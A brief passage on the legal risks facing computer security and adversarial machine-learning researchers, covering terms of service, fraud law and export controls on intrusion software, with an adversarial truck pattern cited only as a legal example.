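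The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes the risks from hacking law, copyright law and terms of service as better understood than before and in some respects smaller, but not gone. It also examines a separate risk from fraud laws when research involves deception. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that such risks mostly deter honest researchers, because criminals ignore terms of service.

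Export controls seem less likely to affect this research. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, added intrusion software to its list of controlled goods in 2013, and that EU Regulation 2021/821 also controls it. Intrusion software is designed to get past a computer's protections and then take data or change how programs run. A pattern on a truck does neither, even if it makes a detector give the wrong answer.

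These controls also generally exempt information that is already public, so an openly published paper on a perturbation method would probably not need a licence. However, separate controls on military goods may cover software that a company privately develops for a foreign army.
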